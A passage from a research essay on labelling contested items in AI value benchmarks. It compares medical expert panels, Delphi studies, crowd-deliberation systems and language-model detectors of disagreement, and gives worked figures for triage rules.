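The results for all 50 items fit either explanation. Chance would leave the overall average unchanged, because low scores drift up while high ones drift down. Guidelines that helped with only five items would barely move the average either. The simulation has the same weakness as the top-tenth comparison. It replaces the most extreme scores with new ratings, so it would tend to show a drop even if neither remedy worked. Despite this bias, its result was not significant.

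Even if the drop is real, it has limited relevance to deliberated labels because the discussions produced guidelines rather than verdicts on individual comments. One guideline reads "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Later raters who follow it will agree with each other, whatever they think of the comment. According to the instructions, no single guideline was correct, and the participants' guidelines only had to settle what to do when people disagree. This is reasonable for toxicity labels, where an employer may mainly want consistency. For a moral item, the equivalent would be telling raters that breaking a promise is wrong even when nobody is harmed, then treating their agreement as a finding about human judgment.

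### Medical panels

Doctors often have to choose treatments for patients unlike those in any clinical trial. In the 1980s, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a way to combine the available evidence with expert judgment. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure. The organisers send a panel of experts a review of the literature and a long list of detailed patient descriptions. For each description, every expert rates a treatment from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms).

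The experts first rate the list at home, without contacting each other. They then meet for a day or two under a moderator, and each receives a sheet with the panel's ratings and their own. They mainly discuss the patients they disagree about, and can amend the descriptions or definitions if these are causing the disagreement. Afterwards, each expert rates every description again individually. Nobody presses them to agree, because the aim is to find out which disagreements are clinical and which came from tiredness or misunderstanding.

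The method has numerical definitions of agreement and disagreement. *A conceptual framework* here refers to a protocol for computer systems that support clinical decisions; *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the default values:

| Panel size | Agreement: ratings outside the third of the scale that contains the median | Disagreement: ratings in each of the ranges 1–3 and 7–9 |
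|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | at most 2 | at least 3 |
| 11–13 | at most 3 | at least 4 |
| 14–16 | at most 4 | at least 5 |

Suppose nine experts rate a treatment 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, which would normally make the treatment appropriate. But three ratings are in the lowest third of the scale and five are in the highest, so the panel disagrees and the treatment counts as uncertain. Ratings of 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have the same median but meet the definition of neither agreement nor disagreement. Benchmark designers who used these cut-offs to choose items for discussion would have to decide whether to include items like this.

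The RAND/UCLA method limits fewer steps to contested items than the triage proposal does. All panelists see the evidence on every patient description before the first rating and rate every description again after the meeting. Only discussion time depends on disagreement. Benchmark builders could copy this by briefing raters on all items, discussing the contested ones and repeating the vote on everything. The briefing alone might then reverse the verdict on an item like the one about psoriasis and the public pool.

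The method is a modified form of Delphi, which RAND developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree. In a Delphi study, participants answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Some organisers drop an item from later rounds once agreement on it passes a threshold, such as 80%. There is no standard threshold, and RAND describes the methodological guidance on Delphi as thin. Dropping agreed items is a small-scale version of the triage proposal and has the same main weakness. An item that passes the threshold once, perhaps by luck, is not reconsidered, while an item that just misses it gets another chance to pass, so the list of agreed items can grow but not shrink.

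Researchers who label medical images often use a simpler rule. Two specialists read each scan separately. If they agree, their label stands, and if they differ, a senior colleague decides or the two readers discuss the scan. Suppose each reader misses a tumour one time in ten, independently of the other. They will then differ on 18% of the scans with tumours, and both will miss the tumour on only 1%. The rule works well in that case, but real readers often make the same mistakes because some tumours are hard for everybody to see. When both readers miss a tumour, they agree, so the scan gets no further review.

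### Crowd workers

Even simple labelling tasks produce disagreement, Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021) explain in *In Search of Ambiguity*, because a worker asked "Is there a dog in this image?" may come across a wolf, a toy or a wax model. Before any labelling, they have workers search for examples that the instructions leave open. The person who ordered the labels decides some of these, and the decided examples go into the instructions. Pradhan and colleagues also describe a system by Bragg and Weld that sets low-agreement items aside. Items that the existing guidelines settle become training examples, and the rest are used to improve the guidelines.

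In *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), several workers label each item, and labels that match are accepted. When labels differ, the workers explain their choices, read one another's explanations and sort the disputed items into groups, such as wolves or toy dogs. The person who ordered the labels can then decide which groups count as dogs. According to Pradhan and colleagues, explanations alone did not make the labels more accurate, but the sorting could still be useful for a value benchmark. If raters disagree about whether it is acceptable to read another person's messages, they could explain whose messages they had in mind. The builders could then write separate items about reading a spouse's messages and a small child's.

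In *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), workers never meet. The first worker answers a question and writes a justification. Later workers answer too, and the first to choose the opposite answer must also justify it. Whenever a justification for the opposite answer exists, the worker reads it and may switch. An item on which all workers agree produces only one unnecessary justification. Waiting for a dissenter before requesting any justification would save work on easy questions, but the researchers preferred to have an argument ready. If five workers answer yes, yes, no, no and yes, three of them read an opposing argument within ten small tasks, while under the waiting rule it takes twelve.

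The researchers tested the system on 20 difficult sentences, asking whether each one showed that a person had lived in a certain place. For the same money, it reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability. (Pradhan and colleagues write that plain votes did better on a fixed budget, but the original figures contradict them.) To reach 84%, the researchers had to select workers who wrote more complex justifications. The right answer was yes for all 20 sentences, so anything that nudged workers towards yes would have looked like an improvement.

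A further experiment is more worrying for value benchmarks. Arguments by the researchers changed workers' answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but about the same share of those changes led to the right answer. The researchers could discover this because they had an answer key, which moral items lack.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stored arguments with live conversation. It pairs two workers only if they gave different answers, and no pair discusses the same question twice. The process ends when all pairs who still disagree have already talked, or earlier if the organisers set a threshold for agreement. On 23 questions of the kind used for MicroTalk, conversation raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while reading a stored argument raised it by 6.8. On seven word-association puzzles with many possible answers,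 the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

Each conversation took 225 seconds of worker time on average, compared with 13.6 seconds for reading a stored argument and reconsidering, and workers were paid ten times as much for a conversation. Chen and colleagues also examined why workers changed their answers. On the questions about where people had lived, 79% of the changes followed a partner's argument, 18% came from learning a rule of the task, and 3% from agreeing on what a concept meant. A value benchmark could also record the reasons for changes, which would help separate changes of mind from corrected misreadings.

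All these gains are in accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Schaekermann et al. (2018) point out that the earlier crowd systems assumed every disagreement can be resolved. Discussing a contested moral item may or may not change the verdicts, and neither outcome by itself shows that the resulting label is better.

The idea of using disagreement to direct expensive attention has since spread to language models. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to decide where human experts should concentrate when they revise the instructions for a large annotation project.

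### How many items each rule refers

The amount of dissent that should trigger a discussion depends on how many people rate each item. The following table applies several rules to the hypothetical benchmark, in which 800 items split 95 to 5 and 200 split 70 to 30. It gives the expected number of items each rule refers to discussion if the raters are a random sample of the population.

| Rule | Of 800 consensus items | Of 200 contested items |
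|---|---|---|
| Two raters differ | 76 | 84 |
| At least one of three raters differs | 114 | 126 |
| At least one of five raters differs | 181 | 166 |
| At least three of nine raters are on each side | 7 | 107 |
| The minority exceeds 10% of the whole population | 0 | 200 |

The two-reader rule from medical imaging suits experts who usually agree, but it doesn't suit a divided public. It would miss 116 of the 200 contested items. On 18 of these, both raters would happen to hold the minority view, and the benchmark would record that view as the survey label.

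Referring every item with at least one dissenter catches more contested items as the number of raters grows, but it also refers more consensus items. With 20 raters, it would send 513 of the 800 consensus items to discussion, and with several hundred it would send practically all of them. Large surveys therefore need a rule based on the size of the minority. The nine-rater rule, adapted from the RAND/UCLA definition of disagreement, sends almost no consensus items to discussion but misses nearly half of the contested ones. Only the last rule sorts the items perfectly, and it requires knowing how the whole population would answer.

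### A procedure for a value benchmark

*Wikibench* (2024) produces a dataset for evaluating AI systems, which is closer to a value benchmark than anything the procedures above produce. Wikipedia editors label edits, and Wikibench's pages point them to edits that need more labels or discussion. Each edit has a primary label that anyone can change to better reflect the consensus, so it can differ from the majority vote. Participants said the system made disagreements easy to find. But editors choose what to discuss, so an edit's final label may depend on who takes an interest in it.

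A benchmark that follows the triage proposal needs a fixed rule. Its builders could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what the score should represent. This means choosing the people whose verdicts count, the population of items that the benchmark stands for, and whether correct individual labels or an accurate average matters more.
2. Test the wording. Ask a small group what situation each item brought to mind, add missing context and test the item again. Choose who approves the changes, because an editor can remove the dispute along with the ambiguity.
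3. Survey every item. Choose the number of raters, the answer scale, and whether raters read a briefing first. Decide also how they can report that an item is unclear, for example by marking a range.
4. Set the triage rule. Choose a measure of division and a threshold, and decide whether the threshold applies to the population as a whole or to each group within it. Say what happens to items too close to the threshold for the survey to classify reliably.
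5. Choose any other grounds for referral. Specialists could flag items on which the public probably holds a false belief.
6. Decide what to do if the rule refers more items than the budget allows. The builders could discuss the most divided items first or draw at random from the referred ones.
7. Choose the size of the audit sample, a random sample of consensus items that goes to deliberation anyway as a check on the survey labels.
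8. Design the discussions. Choose whether participants come from the original survey, how large the groups are, whether they talk live or in writing, and who moderates. Choose who writes the briefings and who checks them for balance. Writing them before the survey saves time but wastes work on items that never reach discussion.
9. Collect the new verdicts privately, so that participants don't have to contradict their group in public. Choose whether they vote again only on the items they discussed or on all of them. Decide whether the label is the majority verdict or the whole spread, and what label an item gets if the vote is tied.
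10. Set a stopping rule. Choose the maximum number of rounds and whether an item that has left the process can return.
11. Publish both labels for every referred item, together with the reason for its referral and the number of people behind each label. Fix all the earlier choices before looking at any model's answers, because otherwise the builders could pick the threshold at which a favoured model scores best.

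## Detecting contested items before deliberation

Under the triage proposal, the benchmark's builders survey people on every item to collect labels, and the same answers show how divided people are. A separate detector is useful if it shows which items need more survey answers, or if it finds doubtful labels that the survey cannot reveal. Proposed detectors range from a pilot with five raters per item to groups of language models that imitate a discussion. Nearly all of them detect disagreement, so other methods are needed to find verdicts that rest on false beliefs.

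### A small pilot survey

In the hypothetical benchmark, 200 items split 70 to 30 and 800 split 95 to 5. Suppose the builders ask five randomly chosen people about each item and refer it if anyone dissents. The chance that all five agree on a 70–30 item is

$$0.7^5 + 0.3^5 \approx 0.17$$

so about 34 of the 200 contested items pass as consensus items. The same rule needlessly sends about 181 of the 800 consensus items to deliberation, which is more than half of all the items it refers.

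With more raters, the builders can set a threshold below unanimity:

| Raters per item | Agreement that counts as consensus | Contested items missed, of 200 | Consensus items referred, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 34 | 181 |
| 20 | at least 80% | 48 | 2 |
| 20 | at least 90% | 7 | 60 |
| 100 | at least 80% | 3 | 0 |
| 100 | at least 90% | 0 | 9 |

With an 80% agreement threshold, an item that splits the rater population 70–30 still passes as uncontested about 24% of the time with 20 raters and about 2% with 100. Twenty raters miss more such items than five raters under a unanimity rule, because the 80% threshold allows up to four dissenters.

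With 20 raters, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% adds 99 deliberations. At the example's flip rates (30% for contested items and 5% for consensus items), those deliberations would correct about 15 labels, or one for every six or seven items discussed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each deliberation costs.

A real benchmark would be harder to sort, because its items don't fall into two groups with a wide gap between them. An item that splits 85 to 15 passes a 90% threshold about one time in ten even with 100 raters. One that splits exactly 90 to 10 passes about half the time, however many raters there are.

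At 50 cents a rating, the rate workers earned on the word task in the *Judgment Sieve* experiment, a pilot with five ratings for each of 1,000 items costs $2,500, and one with 100 ratings per item costs $50,000. Builders could save some of this by asking ten people about every item and continuing to 100 only where somebody dissents. About 515 items would continue, so the pilot would need roughly 56,000 ratings instead of 100,000. With the 80% threshold, it would miss about nine contested items instead of three.

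All these figures assume attentive raters drawn at random from the right population. If a tenth of the raters click at random, a 95–5 item appears to split 90.5 to 9.5, almost exactly on the 90% line. A 70–30 item hardly changes. Careless raters therefore mainly cause needless referrals, and a larger sample of equally careless raters doesn't help.

### Predicting disagreement from an item's text

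A trained program can read thousands of items at almost no cost. Zhang and Çöltekin trained programs to predict how much raters disagree, using three datasets of online posts rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity. They converted each post into a list of numbers with a ready-made language encoder, then trained small networks on half of the posts and tested them on a quarter. Some networks predicted the variance of the ratings directly. Others predicted how many raters would choose each point on the scale, and the researchers calculated the variance from those predictions.

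The two approaches did about equally well. The rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was around 0.3 for toxicity, between 0.34 and 0.39 for offensiveness, and between 0.42 and 0.45 for hatefulness. If the builders of a 1,000-item benchmark sent the 200 items with the highest predicted variance to deliberation, they would find about 66 of the 200 most divided items at a correlation of 0.3 and about 82 at 0.45, compared with 40 if they picked at random. These estimates assume that both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped. Having five raters per item works much better but costs more.

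Noise in the ratings explains part of the shortfall. Most posts in the offensiveness and toxicity data had four or five ratings, so the observed variance in ratings depends heavily on who happened to rate each post, which no program can predict from the text. The hatefulness data had about 11 ratings per post and gave the highest correlations. This fits the explanation, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

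The programs did worst on the posts that matter most for triage. When the Opposition Index was close to 1, meaning that raters formed two opposed camps, the predicted value stayed around 0.4. The programs also failed to distinguish moderate variance from high variance. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such posts were too rare to learn from, that some of the apparent polarisation was noise, and that some came from the raters' politics or experience, which the text doesn't contain.

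One apparently strong result is empty. On the toxicity data, the programs scored 0.92 at predicting whether raters would differ at all. The score is $F_1$, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are divided) with recall (the share of divided items that get flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Raters differed on around 85% of these posts, so a program that flagged every post would have a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1, and would also score 0.92.

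Judging whether a post is offensive is quite different from reaching a moral verdict. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) predicted whether four annotators would see the same values behind each argument on a controversial topic. For instance, one annotator might read an argument for a multi-party system as an appeal to equal opportunity, while another reads it as an appeal to achievement. The researchers counted an argument as subjective if at least one annotator differed from the others.

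One study compared two approaches for detecting contested arguments. The inferred approach imitated each annotator separately and flagged an argument when the imitations disagreed. The direct approach learned from examples of agreement and disagreement without modelling individual annotators. The inferred approach had an $F_1$ score between 0.25 and 0.36, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for the direct approach and 0.51 for random guessing.

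The inferred approach, which imitates individual annotators, oddly did worse than random guessing, and the balance of the data may be part of the reason. For the direct approach, Homayounirad and colleagues added paraphrases until subjective and non-subjective arguments were about equally common, which they couldn't do for the inferred approach. A random guesser's precision equals the share of subjective cases, and the reported precision was 0.53, so the guessing baseline apparently used balanced data. If only a quarter of the cases had been subjective, guessing would have had an F1 score of 0.33, about the same as the inferred approach. The direct approach probably is better, since small errors in imitating four people add up, but the gap may be smaller than it looks.

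The balance also affects the detector's precision in use. The best version, a fine-tuned Llama model, had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.76. If half of its test cases were subjective, it wrongly flagged about 14% of the others. At that rate, in the hypothetical benchmark, where only a fifth of the items are contested, it would find 152 of the 200 contested items but also flag 116 consensus items, and its precision would fall to 0.57.

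Adding such a detector to a pilot could still be useful. The five raters miss 34 contested items because of chance in which raters are drawn, which is unrelated to the items' wording, so a text-based detector should find these items as often as any other contested items. It would catch about 26 of the 34, miss the other 8, and refer about 90 more consensus items for deliberation. Doubling the pilot to ten raters would give a comparable result, with 6 contested items missed.

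This calculation uses scores from a different task. People can disagree about which values an argument appeals to and still give the same verdict on its conclusion. Training a detector on verdicts would require thousands of moral items with several ratings each, which a benchmark of 1,000 items doesn't have. Its builders would have to train the detector on other people's items, and the results might not carry over to their own.

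### Asking a language model how people would split

Benchmark builders can ask a general-purpose language model to predict disagreement without supplying training data. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models the instructions that human annotators had probably received and asked the models to predict how the annotators split. The items came from five datasets on hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and positive, negative or ambiguous emotions in online posts.

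The researchers could predict how annotators would split on an item by asking a model what share would say yes, or by asking it ten times for the most likely answer and counting the replies. Asking for the share gave the better correlation with human variance in 95% of 120 comparisons, while asking repeatedly was better at finding the majority answer. Benchmark builders who want to know where people disagree should therefore not rely on how often a model's answer changes.

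Even the highest correlations between predicted and actual variance were modest, at 0.46 for hate speech and 0.18 for ambiguous emotions. Much smaller models did better on four of the five datasets after training on thousands of human-labelled items, but they failed almost completely on the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Ni and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better.

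Their most useful finding for value benchmarks is that training models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rarely made them better at predicting strong disagreement. On items that strongly divided the annotators, these models came closer to the true split than ordinary ones in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped. In 85% of 40 cases examined where the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning-trained model treated everyone as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model took people's different backgrounds into account. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step generally improved their predictions, so reasoning itself was not the problem.

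Predictions that correlate well with real disagreement can still lead to poor referrals if they are consistently too low. Suppose a model predicts minorities of 10% and 20% for two items whose real minorities are 40% and 50%. It ranks them correctly, but a rule that counts 90% predicted agreement as consensus would fail to refer the first item. Builders can avoid this by referring a fixed number of items with the largest predicted minorities, or by adjusting the predictions using real survey answers for a few hundred items.

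On moral topics, the errors seem to lean towards too much agreement. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared how much moral scores for each topic varied between countries in model outputs and in World Values Survey and Pew data. The models' scores varied less. Homosexuality was among the most divisive topics in both surveys, yet Qwen and BLOOM placed it among the topics with the most agreement. BLOOM is from 2022, and differences between countries are not the same as differences within one, but a detector with this fault would miss some of the most obviously contested items in a benchmark.

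### Disagreement among models

Builders can also put an item to several models and refer it when their verdicts differ. The best evidence for this comes from text classification. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. Thirteen models applied the same instructions as the three researchers, who coded the texts without consulting one another. If a share $p$ of the models says yes to a text, the models' disagreement is

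$$2p(1-p)$$

which runs from 0 when they all agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. On tasks where the human coders were fairly consistent, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the three agreed and 0.250 for texts that divided them. On less consistent tasks, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. So the models disagree about three times as much where people do. Two dissenters among 13 models produce a value of 0.26, which gives an idea of how small the signal is on a single text.

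Nakamura and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to unclear texts and instructions. In one task, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also came closer to the human coders. The researchers therefore recommend using disagreement among models to choose texts for human review and to improve the instructions.

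Disagreement between models can help test a value benchmark's wording before the survey. If some models read "another person's messages" as a spouse's and others as a small child's, the item needs an edit. But an item about the death penalty can be clear and still divide the public, and models with similar training may all give the same answer to it.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) looks more directly at moral verdicts. Five frontier models judged 100 scenarios without extended reasoning, agreeing on 79 and splitting on 21. The 21 included ticking-bomb torture, taboo acts that harm nobody, gene editing of embryos, and variants of the case in which pushing a man off a footbridge would save several others. Philosophers dispute many of these, which is encouraging, but the study collected no human ratings to show whether people also disagree more about the 21. Philosophers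 may argue for decades about a case on which the public largely agrees. A proper check could use the dilemmas that Russo and colleagues grouped by level of human agreement.

Turning on extended reasoning created disagreement on a few scenarios where the models had agreed before, so the list of referred items would depend partly on whether extended reasoning is on. It would also depend on which models the builders use to detect disagreement. If these include the models they plan to test, those models' answers would influence which questions they are tested on.

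Consistent answers from models also aren't necessarily right. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), models looking for moralising speech agreed with one another about as much as human annotators did, but the models that were worst at the task were the most consistent when the prompt changed. If several models consistently make the same mistake, they will agree on an item whether or not it divides people.

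### Simulated discussions

To find items worth discussing, builders might simulate the discussion and refer an item for deliberation if the simulated participants still disagree at the end. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested how well such simulations match human deliberation.

The human data, DeliData, contain 500 small online groups that discussed a logic puzzle. Participants see four cards and a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to test it. The right answer is the vowels and the odd numbers. Everyone answers before and after the discussion.

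Shao replayed 100 of the groups with one language-model agent per participant. Each agent received that person's first answer. In the main version, Shao also instructed the agent to reason from that answer and defend it, and reminded it every turn. Agents could speak or pass. They ran on a DeepSeek model, in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode. A group reached full consensus if all final answers were identical.

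The measured consensus rate among the human groups depends on the scoring. About a fifth of the participants never wrote anything, and the dataset carries their old answers forward, which gives a rate of only 24%. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everybody spoke. Of these, 51.1% reached full consensus, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data. A second comparison, which uses only the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gives almost the same gaps (34 and 44 percentage points), and Shao's preregistered comparison gives even larger ones.

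The puzzle is famous, so the agents might have agreed because they knew the answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning mode still reached consensus in 98.7% of groups, but 74% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer. The consensus also did not always come from discussion. With the familiar cards, hiding the other agents' messages reduced the chat mode's consensus rate from 87% to 31%, but reduced the reasoning mode's only from 100% to 91%.

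If simulated groups behaved like this on moral items, a builder who referred only the items they left unresolved would miss most of the contested ones. Of the 45 human groups, 48.9% stayed divided, compared with 14.8% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 4.4% in reasoning mode. Even if every divided simulated group matched a divided human group, the simulation would identify only about 30% of the divided human groups in chat mode and 9% in reasoning mode.

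A builder might instead refer items on which the simulation predicts that the verdict will change. This could cause the opposite error, needless referrals, because simulated discussion seems to change answers too much. Average accuracy improved in 61% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 85% in reasoning mode, compared with 41% of the human groups. This comparison is less certain, because the human figure rises to 77% if partly correct answers earn partial credit.

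Agents can converge on the right answer to a logic puzzle, but moral items may not have one. When Shao also replayed a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents kept to their assigned opinions more than the students had and converged less. The discussion involved only 20 students in five groups, so this is weak evidence, but *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) found something similar on a larger scale. In 1,980 simulated discussions of 12 citizens' assembly topics, groups of five agents started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Their views then moved further apart, whereas human views usually move closer together. Giving the agents personas did not produce the human pattern.

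These results make simulated discussion a poor basis for referrals at present. The direction of the error appears to change with the task, so builders may not be able to correct for it as they could for a constant overstatement of consensus. For moral items, the error may be the opposite of the error in the puzzle. Simulated groups that start too similar and end too far apart could produce both kinds of referral error in the same benchmark.

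### Finding verdicts that depend on facts

None of the methods so far would flag the item about psoriasis and the public pool, because 95% of the townspeople agree on it, and even a perfect model of public opinion would predict that agreement. In the hypothetical benchmark, deliberation would flip the labels of 5% of the 800 consensus items. A perfect detector of division would leave these 40 wrong labels in place, while helping to correct 60 among the contested items. Some of the 40 may be fact-sensitive, and finding those requires questions about what people believe.

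The simplest addition to the survey is to ask raters for their reasons. If many of them write that a swimmer with psoriasis would infect others, somebody can check that claim. As Smyth argues, people often find such reasons after they have reached a verdict, so the stated reasons will make some items look more fact-sensitive than they are. Builders could also ask raters a version of Smyth's question, whether they would change their answer if psoriasis turned out not to be contagious. This takes a few seconds per rater, but it relies on people to predict their own reactions.

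A survey can also ask about the belief itself and compare the verdicts of people who do and don't hold it. This works badly when nearly everyone is wrong. If 4% of 500 respondents know that psoriasis isn't contagious, the comparison rests on 20 people. If six of them would turn the swimmer away, the true share among informed people could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Those 20 may also be nurses or have psoriasis themselves, and so differ from other respondents in more than what they know.

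Giving raters the fact avoids this problem. The builders show a short briefing to a random half of the raters and compare the two halves' answers. This is better than asking the same raters twice, because people who have just answered may want to seem consistent.

Such a test is cheapest for lopsided items, which measures of division don't flag. A briefing has to reduce agreement by more than 45 points to flip a 95–5 item, and 30 people in each half are enough to detect a drop that large. A 55–45 item flips after a shift of just over five points, which takes about 1,600 people in each half to detect reliably, so the builders might as well send closely divided items straight to deliberation. Briefing 30 additional people on each of the 800 consensus items would take 24,000 answers, or $12,000 at 50 cents each, plus the cost of writing the briefings.

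Writing the briefings is the harder part, since somebody has to suspect that a particular fact matters. That suspicion can come from raters' reasons or from specialists. A briefing also tests only the facts it contains, so it would miss the item about equal inheritance, where people lacked an example rather than a fact.

A third approach sorts items by question type. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) divides 59 groups of questions from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, into three classes. Prescriptive questions concern how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. Descriptive questions concern the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair. Primitive questions concern basic convictions and personal practices, such as belief in God or how often someone attends religious services.

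Two of the researchers labelled the groups independently and agreed on 79.7% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.65. The researchers kept the 35 groups that either labeller had called prescriptive, added six after a second look, and dropped the other 18. Two people can do this in a few hours, and it would remove factual questions, such as whether elections are fair, that don't belong in a value benchmark. A model shouldn't lose points for contradicting a misinformed majority on such questions.

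But dropping the descriptive questions doesn't remove the fact-sensitive ones, because people's answers to prescriptive questions can also depend on what they believe the facts are. "A public pool is right to turn away a swimmer with psoriasis" is prescriptive, and so is the question of whether a country spends too much on foreign aid. Both would stay in the benchmark with their survey labels, although the majority verdict on each rests on a factual mistake.

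Agarwal and colleagues developed their classes to select material for training models, and tested only whether two people apply them consistently. KFF's poll on foreign aid is closer to what a benchmark needs, because the majority view changed once people heard the true figure. But the poll shows the method working on just one item, where the pollsters already knew which fact to supply and no deliberation followed.

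A full test would apply a detector to a large set of items, hold deliberations on all of them, and check whether the flagged items flip more often than the rest. The studies of text-based prediction and of predicted human splits did not do this either, and checked their detectors only against how much raters disagreed.

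## Which items deliberation changes

The triage rule assumes that discussion changes verdicts on contested items but not on consensus items. Evidence on contested items comes mainly from experiments in which strangers discuss items they labelled differently. There is less evidence on consensus items, and the best of it comes from Deliberative Polls.

### When discussion settles a disagreement

Many disagreements survive discussion, and Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tried to find out which ones. In one task, paid online workers judged whether each of 40 short Amazon reviews was sarcastic. Earlier raters had split three to two on these reviews. In the other task, workers judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Sarcasm has no agreed definition, whereas the task about places came with a written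 definition.

Each worker labelled ten items alone. Software then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. The members typed arguments to each other over two rounds, then each privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". A case counted as settled only if everyone in the group chose the same original label. Because some workers dropped out, 102 of the 308 groups in the analysis had only two members, who disagreed.

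The paper gives no overall settlement rate, but one of its tests implies a minimum. The researchers asked whether half of 136 three-person groups that began split two to one ended up unanimous for the majority's label. The test statistic of 0.60 fits either 63 or 73 groups doing so, which means discussion settled at least 46% of these cases. In the other groups, either the members stayed divided or the dissenter persuaded the other two. The paper doesn't separate these outcomes, though only the second would change a benchmark's majority label.

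The reasons workers gave for a disagreement predicted whether their group settled it. If every member called the item subjective after the discussion, the odds of a settlement were about a ninth as high as when nobody did. A group with an otherwise 60% chance of settling would have a chance of about 15%. The odds were just under a quarter as high when workers blamed a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. But workers gave these reasons when they already had a good idea of whether the discussion had failed, so some may have been explaining the failure. A triage rule would need reasons given before the discussion, which the researchers collected but left out of the model.

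The level of initial disagreement was a poor predictor of whether people would settle a dispute. The sarcasm task produced clearly more disagreement than the other task, but its disputes were no harder to settle, and if anything slightly easier. Groups split two to one had about half the odds of settling as evenly split pairs, perhaps partly because three people had to agree instead of two. The researchers were surprised that groups also settled less often when everyone wrote about the same amount. The lack of agreement may have caused the equal participation, since everyone has a reason to keep writing when nobody is winning the argument.

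Neither task involves a moral verdict, and every group began with a disagreement. The experiment therefore shows that a referral can easily end without a verdict, but it can't show how discussion would affect items people agree on.

### What to record when people stay divided

*Deliberative Distortions*, a study of small-group discussions, defines deliberation as an open-minded weighing of the merits, which may or may not yield a consensus. Benchmark builders therefore need a way to label items that remain split after deliberation.

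The simplest label is the spread of final verdicts. Dumitrache and colleagues likewise designed their method of combining crowd answers to preserve a sentence's ambiguity in the data. Spreads are awkward to score, though. If a discussion ends 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority verdict is 40 points away from the label. To match the label, it would have to give the minority verdict in 40% of its runs, and few people would want a model to be that erratic. Asking the model to estimate what share of informed people would give each verdict avoids this problem, but it tests the model's knowledge of people's values more than its own verdict.

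A conditional verdict suits disputes in which people have different cases in mind. For example, participants who disagree about reading another person's messages might all accept that it is wrong unless the person is a small child in one's care. In a value benchmark, the item's label could include a rule like those that discussion groups wrote in *Judgment Sieve*. This only works if participants agree on the condition, because otherwise they will still disagree about which exceptions to allow.

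Builders can also record no verdict. They might remove the item from the score, or give credit to a model that describes the question as disputed. Offering participants an "irresolvable" option allows this, but tired participants can choose it to avoid further deliberation. Schaekermann and colleagues tried to prevent that by promising each worker 50 cents for every case on which the whole group chose the correct answer, including "irresolvable" where experts considered that correct. This bonus can't be used for moral items, because they have no such correct answer.

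Items with several options sometimes allow a compromise label. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analysed nine Deliberative Polls from Texas, Connecticut, Britain and Australia. One asked residents around New Haven, Connecticut, how far their towns should share property-tax revenue. The options run from none to compulsory:

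| First choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full local control | 43 | 23 |
| Voluntary agreements between towns | 14 | 51 |
| State incentives to share | 48 | 44 |
| Compulsory sharing | 15 | 12 |

After the discussion, no option had a majority of first choices, but 80% of participants ranked the options in a way that fits this order, up from 52%. For example, someone who ranks local control first fits the order if she ranks voluntary agreements second and compulsory sharing last. When enough rankings fit, the middle person's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. That favourite was state incentives before the discussion and voluntary agreements after it. A benchmark could record the winner as the label and publish the spread next to it.

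The method fails where people don't see the options as points on one line. Three of the Texas polls asked participants to rank goals for electricity supply, such as low cost, a clean environment and creating jobs. Even after deliberation, no single ordering of the goals along a line fitted more than 58% of the rankings.

### Thirteen issues before and after deliberation

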